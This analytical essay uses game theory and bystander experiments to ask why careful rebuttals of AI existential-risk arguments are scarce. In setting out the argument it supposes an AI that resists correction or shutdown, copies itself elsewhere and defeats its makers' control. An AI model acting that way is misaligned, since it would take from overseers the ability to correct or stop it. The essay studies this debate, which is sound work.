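# Careful rebuttals as a public good: does free-riding explain why AI risk arguments go unanswered?

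## What it means to say that rebuttals are missing

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and since 2023 leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of the same outcome. Many of their colleagues disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Some authors who have looked at the literature say that sceptics have published very few detailed refutations, although one would expect them to, given how widely specialists disagree.

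In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a preprint from January 2025, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues describe an asymmetry. Academics who worry about extinction have written books and articles about it. Their critics mostly reply in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and "hardly any scholarly publications" develop a systematic case against the worry. The paper names one exception, a 2022 article by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Swoboda and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, which *Ethics and Information Technology* published in November 2025.

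The claim rests on its authors' reading of the field; they give no count. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. So it matters that writers with opposite sympathies have noticed something similar. In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) regard much of the talk of extinction as speculation and want attention to move to how companies and governments use AI now. They searched two large databases of academic journals, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and concluded that, with only a few exceptions, researchers do not examine the plausibility of these futures nearly enough. Their sample included only papers focused on existential risk, so it could have missed critics who avoided that vocabulary.

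It is harder to say how many researchers reject the arguments, because the survey evidence is mixed. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, 55% of the 671 people asked attributed public concern about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, however, 54% called the alignment problem (an advanced system gives people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want) very important or among the most important problems in the field. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a figure of 51% for the next round, which AI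 Impacts ran in December 2024.

So about half of that later sample put the chance below 10%. Outright sceptics must be fewer, since someone who answers 3% has not exactly rejected the argument. But the surveys may miss some sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part because many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Opinion may also be changing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

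In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI, and 5.1% named hype. Researchers with either of the last two worries have some motive to correct a mistaken argument. These figures don't count the researchers who might write a refutation, but they suggest that there are at least hundreds of sceptical experts, which ought to be plenty if one good refutation is enough.

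### What a rebuttal has to hit

AI risk arguments come in several versions, some of which turn on misuse of AI by people. The most prominent concerns a system that pursues goals of its own. In plain words, the outline that Swoboda and colleagues give runs as follows:

1. It is very hard to specify what we want an AI system to do, and a flawed specification can have perverse results.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will probably find certain intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged.
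3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may become far more intelligent than humans in a short time.
4. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or switch it off, it will resist, because of premise 2.
5. A system so much more intelligent than its makers could foresee and defeat their attempts to regain control.

If all five hold, humanity could lose control for good, and might not survive.

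A careful rebuttal states the argument fairly, says which premise or step fails, gives reasons, and meets the obvious answers. The last requirement takes the most work. Bareis and colleagues describe the philosopher David Thorstad's attack on premise 3. He points to physical limits on hardware and to falling research productivity, and doubts that growth in machine intelligence could keep accelerating. An obvious answer is that slower growth might still reach the same level. A critic of premise 3 therefore has to argue either that growth will stop before that level or that slower growth gives people time to deal with what the other premises describe. The critic also has to choose which version of the argument to answer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) starts its outline of the argument a step earlier, with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed",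 and a reply to that claim would not answer anyone who defends the argument on other grounds.

Most public criticism does less than this. Some critics object to a single premise. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI system exterminating them and turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) This is a real objection to premise 5, but any defender would reply, as Swoboda and colleagues do, that such a system would expect the attempt and could have copied itself elsewhere beforehand. Schmidt's objection doesn't address that reply. It may still hold, but someone would have to show how.

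Someone dismisses an argument when they publicly reject it without saying which step fails. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. Her reason may be a good one, but a reader who accepts it still does not know which of the five premises to give up. The investor Marc Andreessen makes the same complaint and adds a more specific one. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning as nine premises, of which he stated only three. In one of those three, he addresses the argument's content by objecting that the imagined AI is clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough for a bug or a literal-minded instruction to derail it. A defender would answer that a system can be very good at reaching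 a goal and still have the wrong one. To turn Andreessen's remark into a careful rebuttal, someone would have to address that answer.

Finally, a critic can change the subject. Many say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. That is a claim about where attention should go, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the five premises are true. Critics often combine this claim with an objection to a premise. In a 2024 interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which bears on premise 1, and then said that the whole idea draws attention from more important things.

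### None, few, shallow, late or elsewhere

If "missing" means that no careful rebuttals exist, the claim is hard to defend, since Swoboda et al. and Bareis et al. each name serious critical papers. If it means that there are few, the natural comparison is with the number of papers that defend the arguments, but nobody in this exchange has published the two counts side by side. The closest available evidence is from Bareis et al., who found a handful of papers, out of 81, in which authors question background assumptions, which is a looser standard than a careful rebuttal.

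Rebuttals may also exist but be shallow, as the reconstruction of Andreessen suggests, or they may come late. Müller and Cannon's article appeared eight years after Bostrom's book. Delay deserves separate treatment because, when people wait for one another to respond, a rebuttal may eventually appear, but only after the argument has had years to spread.

Rebuttals may also be missing only in the sense that they were published outside journals. Grace posted her list of holes in the argument, premise by premise, on the AI Impacts website, so anyone who counts only journal articles will not find it. Swoboda and colleagues have this last sense in mind. If a detailed critique is on a website, somebody was able to write it and did not wait for a colleague to do so, and what needs explaining is why it did not go to a journal.

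### A refutation as a public good

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is a standard example. People free-ride when they enjoy a public good but leave others to pay for it. Because everyone can do this, a group may end up with less of the good than all its members would like.

A refutation of a mistaken argument fits the description of a public good well. Ten thousand people can learn from one refutation as easily as ten can. The author also can't keep anyone from benefiting, because even if a journal charges for the article, readers can repeat its main point to others. But the author alone does the months of work. This assumes the argument is mistaken. A persuasive reply to a sound argument would do harm, although a careful attempt that failed would still help readers see which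 premises hold.

The comparison with street lighting is imperfect. Authors sign their work, so they receive some of the benefit themselves as academic credit (the citations, appointments, grants and standing that a publication brings). If this credit were large enough, experts would compete to write the refutation, and free-riding would not be a concern.

Readers may also disagree on whether an argument has already been rebutted. A group of critics published a letter against the focus on extinction. *It has been a big week in the world of AI governance*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called the critics credible and thoughtful but judged their letter "not an effective refutation". A sceptic who thinks such a letter settled the matter has no reason to write another, while a believer who reads it concludes that no refutation exists.

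### Waiting, low reward and inability

Suppose an expert thinks an AI risk argument is wrong. Let *c* be what she would give up to write a careful rebuttal, *r* the academic credit and other personal benefits she would get from writing it, and *b* how much she values having a good rebuttal exist, whoever writes it. If *r* is greater than *c*, she writes it in any case.

The waiting explanation is that experts could write the rebuttal and would find it worthwhile if nobody else did, but each expects another to write it. This happens when *r* < *c* < *b* + *r*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work would take an expert 300 hours (*c*), that she values the credit at 100 hours of her time (*r*), and that she would give 250 hours to see the argument answered (*b*). If she is the only person who might write the rebuttal, she comes out 50 hours ahead by writing it. If a colleague writes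 it, she comes out 250 hours ahead without doing the work. So she waits, and her colleagues may be reasoning in the same way. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's effort would benefit the whole group but each prefers that someone else make it. Psychologists speak of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person becomes less ready to act as the number of others who could act grows.

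On the low-reward explanation, experts could write the rebuttal, but the effort would outweigh what each of them would gain, even if nobody else will write it: *c* > *b* + *r*. Suppose the same expert cares less, so that an answer to the argument is worth only 50 hours of work to her. With credit included, writing brings her 150 hours' worth of benefit for 300 hours of work, so she declines even if she is certain that no one else will write it. The credit might be even smaller if she could publish only a critical comment, which is a letter, comment or note whose purpose is to criticise an earlier paper. Her rebuttal might save its readers many thousands of hours in total, but she doesn't gain those hours, so the public good goes unsupplied here too, even though no expert is waiting for another to supply it.

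According to the inability explanation, careful rebuttals are missing because nobody has one that would withstand scrutiny. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that many of the reassuring arguments he has met are really intuitions, held by people who are sure that all is well but cannot show him convincing steps to that conclusion. We would expect this if the critics had nothing better, but an expert who had a good argument and didn't want to spend 300 hours on it might well offer the same short reassurance in conversation.

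The explanations predict different responses to a change in circumstances. If the expert learned that none of her colleagues would ever write the rebuttal, she would start writing it under the waiting explanation but not under the low-reward one. A large enough payment would get her to write it in both cases, but it would not produce a sound rebuttal from someone who has none to write. Experts may also stay silent because they think the argument is not worth their time, or because they have a sound judgment against it that they cannot put into words.

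Several of these can be true at once. One expert may be waiting while another finds the reward too low and a third has tried and failed. They can also overlap in one person. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. An expert who has never encountered premise 2 cannot refute it immediately, but she might be able to after some months of reading, in which case those months count toward *c*.

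## Models of who writes a rebuttal when anyone could

Social scientists have studied choices like the expert's since the 1960s, often with accidents and crimes in mind, where each witness hopes someone else will call for help. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described the situation as a game in which one volunteer can provide something for the whole group. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) gives an example closer to the expert's choice. The members of an expert panel all want it to reach the best decision, but paying attention takes effort, and each can rely on a more hardworking colleague.

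### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose there are *N* experts. As before, *b* is the value each of them puts on having a rebuttal exist, *c* is the cost of writing it, and *r* is the private reward to its author. Diekmann's volunteers get no private reward, so his cost corresponds here to *c* − *r*, the net cost. The experts all decide at the same time, without consulting each other. One expert's payoffs are:

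| | At least one colleague writes | No colleague writes |
|---|---|---|
| She writes | *b* − (*c* − *r*) | *b* − (*c* − *r*) |
| She abstains | *b* | 0 |

Suppose the net cost is positive but smaller than *b*. An expert would then write if she knew that nobody else would, and abstain if she knew that a colleague would. An arrangement in which one expert writes and the rest abstain is therefore stable, because no expert would gain by changing only her own choice. There are *N* such arrangements, one for each possible author, and if the experts are alike and can't talk to each other, they have no way to settle on one.

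Game theorists therefore look for a solution in which everyone behaves the same way and abstains with some probability *q*. The chance that all *N* − 1 colleagues abstain is then *q*^(*N* − 1). An expert will leave her choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to her:

*b* − (*c* − *r*) = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

The left side is her payoff from writing. The right side is *b* times the chance that at least one colleague writes. Solving for *q* gives

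*q* = ((*c* − *r*)/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

and the chance that nobody writes is *q* multiplied by itself *N* times:

*q*^*N* = ((*c* − *r*)/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

Nobody has to roll dice for this to apply. We can also read *q* as the share of experts in her position who abstain.

Suppose the net cost is a fifth of the benefit, so that (*c* − *r*)/*b* = 0.2:

| Number of experts | Each abstains | Nobody writes | Two or more write |
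|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 84% | 16.7% | 51% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 19.7% | 48% |

Adding experts makes silence more likely, because each expert becomes less willing to write, and this outweighs the larger number of possible authors. But most of the increase comes with the first ten experts, and the chance of silence never exceeds 20%. The last column shows that waiting also produces duplicates. With 100 experts, two or more rebuttals are more than twice as likely as none.

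*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) points out that players in this solution do no better on average than if they had volunteered. In the game above, an expert who abstains sometimes gets a rebuttal someone else wrote and sometimes gets nothing. On average she gets *b* − (*c* − *r*), the same as she would get for certain by writing. Some game theorists, including John Harsanyi, concluded that rational players should volunteer for certain. If 100 experts did so, they would write 100 rebuttals when one would be enough.

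The percentages are not forecasts, because, as Guha notes, large groups in laboratory versions of the game provide the good more often than the formula implies.

### Racing, waiting and staying out

The formula applies only to the waiting case, where *c* − *r* lies between 0 and *b*. If *r* exceeds *c*, experts race to publish, and if *c* − *r* exceeds *b*, nobody writes.

That last outcome can be very wasteful. Take the expert from the previous section, who values an answer at 50 hours of work but would face a net cost of 200 hours to write it. A hundred experts like her would together value the rebuttal at 5,000 hours, 25 times the net cost. Any five of them could pay one of the group to write it and all be better off, but unless somebody organises the payment, none of them will write it.

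So waiting alone limits how often we should see silence, whereas low reward does not. The limit is (*c* − *r*)/*b*, which can be high. It is 80% for the first expert in the previous section, who valued an answer at 250 hours and had a net cost of 200. But waiting makes silence the usual outcome only when the rebuttal is barely worth writing, and then a small fall in credit would make a waiting expert stay out altogether. Waiting is therefore a weak explanation for sceptical experts' silence if they badly want the argument answered.

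Some real experts may be racing while others wait or stay out. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, sort people by almost the same inequalities. "Let-me-do-it" types get enough satisfaction from doing a good deed themselves to make it worth the trouble. "Last-resort" types will do it if nobody else does, and "no-not-me" types would rather leave it undone. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that Wikipedia and Linux get written because a sizeable minority of people are let-me-do-it types.

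This is also a difficulty for the low-reward explanation. For a rebuttal to go unwritten, every capable expert, even the most enthusiastic, must find it not worth the effort. If 5% of experts were keen to write the rebuttal themselves, a random group of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of containing none of them. Low reward can therefore explain silence in a large field only if something discourages nearly everyone in it, such as a journal policy or the habits of hiring committees. It also matters whether the enthusiasts have the expertise.

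People who always volunteer can make it more likely that nobody acts, if their colleagues overestimate how many of them there are. Guha adds cautious players to the game, who always volunteer because they assume nobody else will. Suppose the net cost of volunteering is a tenth of the benefit and ordinary players believe that a fifth of the group is cautious. In a group of six, ordinary players never volunteer because they expect a cautious colleague to do the work. If only a tenth are actually cautious, Guha calculates a 40% chance that nobody acts, compared with about 6% in the ordinary game. The problem disappears in Guha's groups of ten, because a tenth of the group is then one person, who volunteers.

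### When one expert could do it more cheaply

So far every expert has had the same costs. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, lets costs differ, and the solution by chance then has the odd result that experts with lower costs are less likely to write. With two players, each must abstain just often enough to keep the other indifferent between writing and abstaining, so each abstains with a probability equal to the *other's* ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for a philosopher who already knows the literature and 0.8 for an engineer who would have to learn it. The philosopher then abstains 80% of the time and the engineer only 20%. In Diekmann's own example, three people watch someone drown, and the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

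Diekmann doubted that people behave like this, and his student subjects mostly did the reverse. He preferred the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot talk will settle on whichever arrangement stands out. Here, that means the person who loses least by acting acts and the others do nothing. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how players select among equilibria leads to the same arrangement. The others end up better off than the person who acts, because they give up nothing.

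If experts can coordinate in this way, the size of the group stops mattering. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) calculates how often somebody volunteers in theory. When volunteering costs each member half of what the good is worth to them, somebody volunteers 75% of the time in groups of two and 58% of the time in groups of five. When the cost rises to 70% of the benefit for everyone except one member, theory implies that this low-cost member always volunteers, in both sizes of group, even though the average cost is higher.

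However, the experts have to agree on who the obvious author is, and she has to know it. That may be hard with AI risk arguments, whose premises draw on several disciplines. A machine learning researcher may think that a philosopher should answer the claim about intermediate goals, while the philosopher thinks the claim depends on how people train AI systems. If each regards the other as the obvious author, neither writes the rebuttal. Agreement also doesn't help if the obvious author's net cost exceeds the benefit.

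### Waiting to see who gives in first

Diekmann's players decide once, whereas an expert can check every month whether anyone has published a rebuttal and then decide again. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that when players can observe each other, they have to decide how long to wait. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, had already analysed a waiting game of this kind, which economists call a war of attrition. Each player knows how burdensome acting would be for her but not for the others, and the game ends when someone acts.

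Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2017), in *Preemption contests between groups*, build on that model and show how it works. An expert who waits another month may find that a colleague has written the rebuttal, which saves her the net cost. If nobody has, she has gone a month longer without it. An expert with a low net cost has little to save by waiting, so she gives in early. The expert with the lowest net cost therefore writes first, and nobody duplicates her work, but everyone has had to wait for her. If *k* is an expert's net cost and *T* is how long she waits, then

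d*T*/d*k* = *h*(*k*) × (*N* − 1) × *k* / (*ρ* × (*b* − *k*))

Here *ρ* is the yearly rate at which experts discount later benefits, and *h*(*k*) measures how likely a colleague's net cost is to be almost exactly *k*, given that it isn't lower. Because of the factor *N* − 1, an expert with a given net cost waits nine times as long in a group of ten as in a group of two. But a group of ten is also more likely to include someone with a very low net cost.

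Which effect is larger depends on how net costs vary among the experts. The table gives the wait when *ρ* is 5% a year and the lowest net cost is the average lowest for a group of that size:

| Net costs spread evenly between | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and *b* | 1.9 years | 10 months | 5 weeks |
| *b*/2 and *b* | 12 years | 19 years | 20 years |

In the first row, a large group almost certainly contains someone who could write the rebuttal with negligible effort. In the second row, the effort is at least half of what the rebuttal is worth to each expert, and even a hundred willing experts wait two decades. These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate. At 50% a year, which might suit a debate that people think is urgent, every wait in the table would be a tenth as long.

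The ceiling on silence therefore applies to a single round of decisions. When experts can keep reconsidering, they may all wait a long time, but somebody eventually writes if the net cost is below *b* for all of them. If the reward is too low, nobody writes until something changes. Either explanation would fit the eight years between Bostrom's book and Müller and Cannon's article, because the reward for writing on the subject may have risen in the meantime.

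Competition between groups shortens the wait. Barbieri and colleagues divide the players into rival groups, and the first player to act wins the benefit for her own group only. The more groups there are, the sooner a player with a given cost acts. Two schools of sceptics who each wanted their own reply to become the standard one would therefore have a reason to reply sooner.

### When only the best rebuttal counts

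Contributions to many public goods add up, so two small donations do as much as one large one. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared these with "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution matters, and found that groups tend to fall even further short of what they need with best-shot goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be greatest for best-shot goods, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

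A rebuttal is largely a best-shot good. The AI risk argument above needs all five of its premises, so one decisive refutation of one premise would be enough, and ten weaker attacks on the same premise would add little. But the number of critics may itself persuade some readers, and the argument has several versions, which may need different rebuttals by different people. Needing several volunteers doesn't remove the effect of group size. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024) report in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* that larger groups are still less likely to succeed when a fixed number of volunteers is necessary, even in the most cooperative of the solutions where everyone behaves alike.

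Experts can also write together. Weesie and Franzen found that when volunteers split the cost equally, people volunteer more often, but larger groups still succeed less often than smaller ones. If we apply their formula to the net cost of a fifth used earlier, the maximum chance that nobody writes a rebuttal falls from 20% to about 7%. For a net cost of four-fifths, it falls from 80% to about 65%. This leaves out the trouble of finding co-authors and agreeing on a text. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that each additional volunteer lowers the cost more steeply. If the cost of volunteering is low enough to begin with, larger groups can then be more likely to succeed. That might apply where much of the cost is the awkwardness of criticising colleagues, which is easier to bear in a group.

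### Credit for being first

So far every author has received the same reward *r*, even if several publish. In science, however, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may spread themselves over competing approaches better than scientists who care only about the truth. In 2003 Michael Strevens argued that rewarding only the first discoverer is a good way to divide scientific labour.

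With rebuttals, the rule can also discourage people from writing. Suppose that every author does all the work of writing a rebuttal, only one of them gets the credit, and nobody can see who else is working on one. The first expert from the previous section had *c* = 300, *r* = 100 and *b* = 250. In a very large group of experts like her, the chance that nobody writes rises from 80% to about 83%. The effect is much larger if credit is worth 400 hours, more than the 300 that writing takes. If every author received that credit, everyone would write. If only one receives it, each expert risks doing the work for no credit, and there is a 29% chance that nobody writes. They could avoid this by announcing what they are working on, since an expert who saw that nobody had started would start herself.

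The rule also favours speed. An expert who plans to spend 300 hours on a rebuttal may find that a colleague has published a quick one after 60. If nobody else wrote anything, the expert above would gain a net 50 hours by writing the thorough version (250 + 100 − 300). But if the quick reply already gives her 100 of the 250 hours' worth of benefit, a thorough rebuttal would add only 150, and even with full credit she would lose a net 50 hours. She would then decide not to write one at all, instead of waiting to see whether someone else does. If the quick reply also takes some of the credit, her loss is larger.

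A quick reply may instead help her. It may save her some of the reading, or prompt defenders to answer and start a debate that editors want to continue. In this example, she would write only if the quick reply saved her more than 50 hours or added the equivalent to her credit. Otherwise the field ends up with a short reply and no careful one, although before the short reply appeared every expert was willing to write a careful one if nobody else would. Swoboda and colleagues describe a similar pattern of interviews and opinion pieces, but critics who had nothing better to offer would also produce it.

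### What silence proves

Suppose someone looks for a careful rebuttal and finds none. How much this should lower her confidence that some expert has a sound one, or could produce it, depends on how often such experts would stay silent.

Suppose she starts out 50% confident that a sound rebuttal is available, and assumes that an argument without one always goes unanswered. Imagine 200 arguments like this one, 100 with a sound rebuttal available and 100 without. If experts who have a rebuttal stay silent 20% of the time, 20 of the first 100 arguments go unanswered, along with all of the second 100. Of those 120 unanswered arguments, 20 have a sound rebuttal available, or 17%. If the experts stay silent 60% of the time, the figure is 60 out of 160, or 37.5%. If they always stay silent, it is 100 out of 200, so the silence leaves her estimate at 50%.

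| How often experts who have a sound rebuttal stay silent | Chance that one is available, given silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 37.5% |
| Always | 50% |

These inputs are invented, but the models suggest where such figures might come from. When the net cost of replying is a fifth of the benefit, waiting for someone else to reply produces silence at most 20% of the time. If she thought it equally likely that experts were in that position or that the reward was too low for all of them, she would expect silence 60% of the time. If she were sure the reward was too low, she would always expect silence. The starting point also matters. Someone who began at 90% and expected silence 20% of the time would still put the chance at 64%.

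If experts are waiting for one another, each further year without a rebuttal makes it less likely that a sound one is available, because somebody should have given in and written it by now. But if the reward is too low for anyone to write one, a long silence is no more informative than a short one.

The example simplifies in two ways. Critics without a sound rebuttal may publish an unsound one, so she also has to judge the quality of any rebuttal she finds. And even if no expert has a sound rebuttal, the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has found.

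### Telling the explanations apart

The previous section considered an expert who learns that no colleague will write the rebuttal. A sponsor could create that situation by commissioning one expert and having her colleagues promise not to write. An expert who had only been waiting for a colleague to do it would need no payment, while the less interested expert, who valued an answer at only 50 hours of her time, would need to be paid for at least 150 hours.

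An open offer to pay anyone who writes a good rebuttal has to be more generous than a commission, because it leaves experts free to wait for each other. Suppose the offer gives every author a payment worth 160 hours. This offsets all but 40 of the 200 hours the less interested expert would spend writing, and a rebuttal is worth 50 hours to her. But she and her colleagues are now in a volunteer's dilemma, where the chance that nobody writes can be as high as 80%. The sponsor would have to cover all 200 hours to be sure of a rebuttal. A lack of entries for a modest prize therefore does not show that nobody could have won it.

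More academic credit works in the same direction as payment, although it comes later and may go only to the first author. An argument's fame mainly raises *b*, because a famous mistake does more harm if it goes unanswered. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) reports that greater damage from failure makes a group more likely to produce the good. In the 80% example, doubling *b* from 250 hours to 500 would halve the ceiling to 40%. Fame may also raise *r*, since more people would read and cite the reply. But a famous argument has more defenders, whose answers a careful critic has to meet, so *c* may rise too, although the table assumes it doesn't.

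| If this rises | Waiting explanation | Low-reward explanation | Inability explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the author | Silence becomes rarer and shorter, and ends once payment and credit cover the full cost | No change until the payment makes up the shortfall; then some rebuttals, and more as it grows | More attempts, but none that stands |
| Academic credit | As with payment, but weaker if only the first author gets it | As with payment, but weaker if only the first author gets it | More attempts, but none that stands |
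| Number of capable experts | Each is less likely to write. Silence becomes slightly more likely if they are alike, and may become rarer or shorter if their costs differ | No change if they are alike; if they differ, a better chance that writing is worthwhile for one of them | No change, unless one of the new experts finds a flaw that the others missed |
| Fame of the argument | Silence becomes rarer and shorter | No change until *b* + *r* exceeds *c*; then rebuttals start to appear | More dismissals and failed attempts |

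## Experiments on waiting for someone else to act

The formulas assume that people hold back when others could act instead. Psychologists began to test this after the New York Times reported in 1964 that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese and that none had called the police. Later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it*. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. When many people are watching, each can leave the call to the others, expects only a share of the blame if nobody calls, and may assume that somebody already has.

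### A staged seizure

Darley and Latané put each student alone in a room with an intercom, supposedly to discuss the strains of college life with students in other rooms. The other voices were all recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer and choke, asked for help, and after about two minutes fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the listener could not tell what anyone else was doing. Some students believed that only they had heard him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

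| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before he fell silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports before he falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated, because each session had only one real listener. If each of *n* listeners independently reports with probability *p*, at least one reports with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A student who believed four others were listening was much less likely to act than one who believed they were alone, but a group of five would have been about as likely to get help as a lone listener. The group's help would have come later, though. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped the victim about half the time, whereas none of the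 five would have done so yet.

The largest group had only 13 students, but some details bear on experts who stay silent. The students who did nothing were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help, but nobody who had failed to act within three minutes of the end of the seizure acted later. The war of attrition model, in which the person with the lowest net cost eventually gives in, leaves out people who stay undecided.

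Students who believed others were listening said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did, although the response rates suggest that it had. An expert who is waiting for a colleague to write a rebuttal might likewise sincerely deny doing so.

In one variation, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, which would be unexpected if people left a task to whoever is obviously best placed to do it. Darley and Latané point out that this help takes no medical skill, because anybody can go and find the experimenter. Refuting a premise about how AI systems form goals does take skill, so experts may defer to a specialist more than these students did.

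### Playing for money

Economists have run the volunteer's dilemma in the laboratory with cash payments. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, whereas the theory predicts they should be more likely to have none.

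In their game, everyone received 1 unit of money if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 at stake for each player. *Application*, a chapter of an online book on statistical modelling, re-analyses their data and estimates how often people volunteered at each group size. The table compares these estimates with the equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability, and shows how often nobody would volunteer in each case.

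| Group size | Each volunteers, in theory | Each volunteers, fitted to the data | Nobody volunteers, in theory | Nobody volunteers, from the fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by adding noise to the theory. They assume that people usually choose the option that pays more, but stray from it more often when the two options are worth nearly the same. This pulls everyone's rate of volunteering towards one half. In a group of 12, where the original theory predicts a rate of 12%, the noise adds a few volunteers, which is enough in a large group to make it rare that nobody volunteers.

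The same noise probably would not help with rebuttals, because people may volunteer on a whim when they stand to lose a small sum, but not when it takes 300 hours of work. Individual players also differed more than noise alone could explain, so Goeree and colleagues tried two additions to the model. One was a "warm glow" from volunteering, which works like the private reward *r*. The other was a dislike of volunteering when someone else does too. An expert who strongly dislikes duplication might stay silent even if the credit alone would make the work worthwhile, because she fears that a colleague is already writing a rebuttal.

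Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decide once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteered when it cost €5 | Volunteered when it cost €8 | Groups with at least one volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% at €5, 41% at €8 |
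| 15 | 20% | 11% | All 12 |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | Both |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | Both |

When volunteering cost €8, four-fifths of the benefit, the equilibrium formula gives a large group an 80% chance of having no volunteers. It predicts that each member of a group of 92 would volunteer about once in 400 games, but about 17 of the 92 people who played at that price volunteered. Kopányi-Peuker ran only one group of this size at each price, but at such rates a second group would almost certainly have had volunteers too. All six of her groups of 15 at that price also had at least one volunteer, though this took some luck, since about one such group in six should have none if each member volunteers 11% of the time.

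So the laboratory evidence contradicts the more pessimistic half of the theory. Isaac et al. reached a compatible result in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, which tested groups of 4 to 100 people on public goods to which everyone can contribute a little. They found that larger groups do not necessarily provide less.

Most volunteers in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment said afterwards that they had wanted to make sure of earning something themselves. Those who didn't volunteer tended to say that they had expected others to. Economics students volunteered less than other students. This may be because people who recognise a free-riding problem are more likely to free-ride, or because the people who choose economics already differ from other students.

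### Who wants to do it themselves

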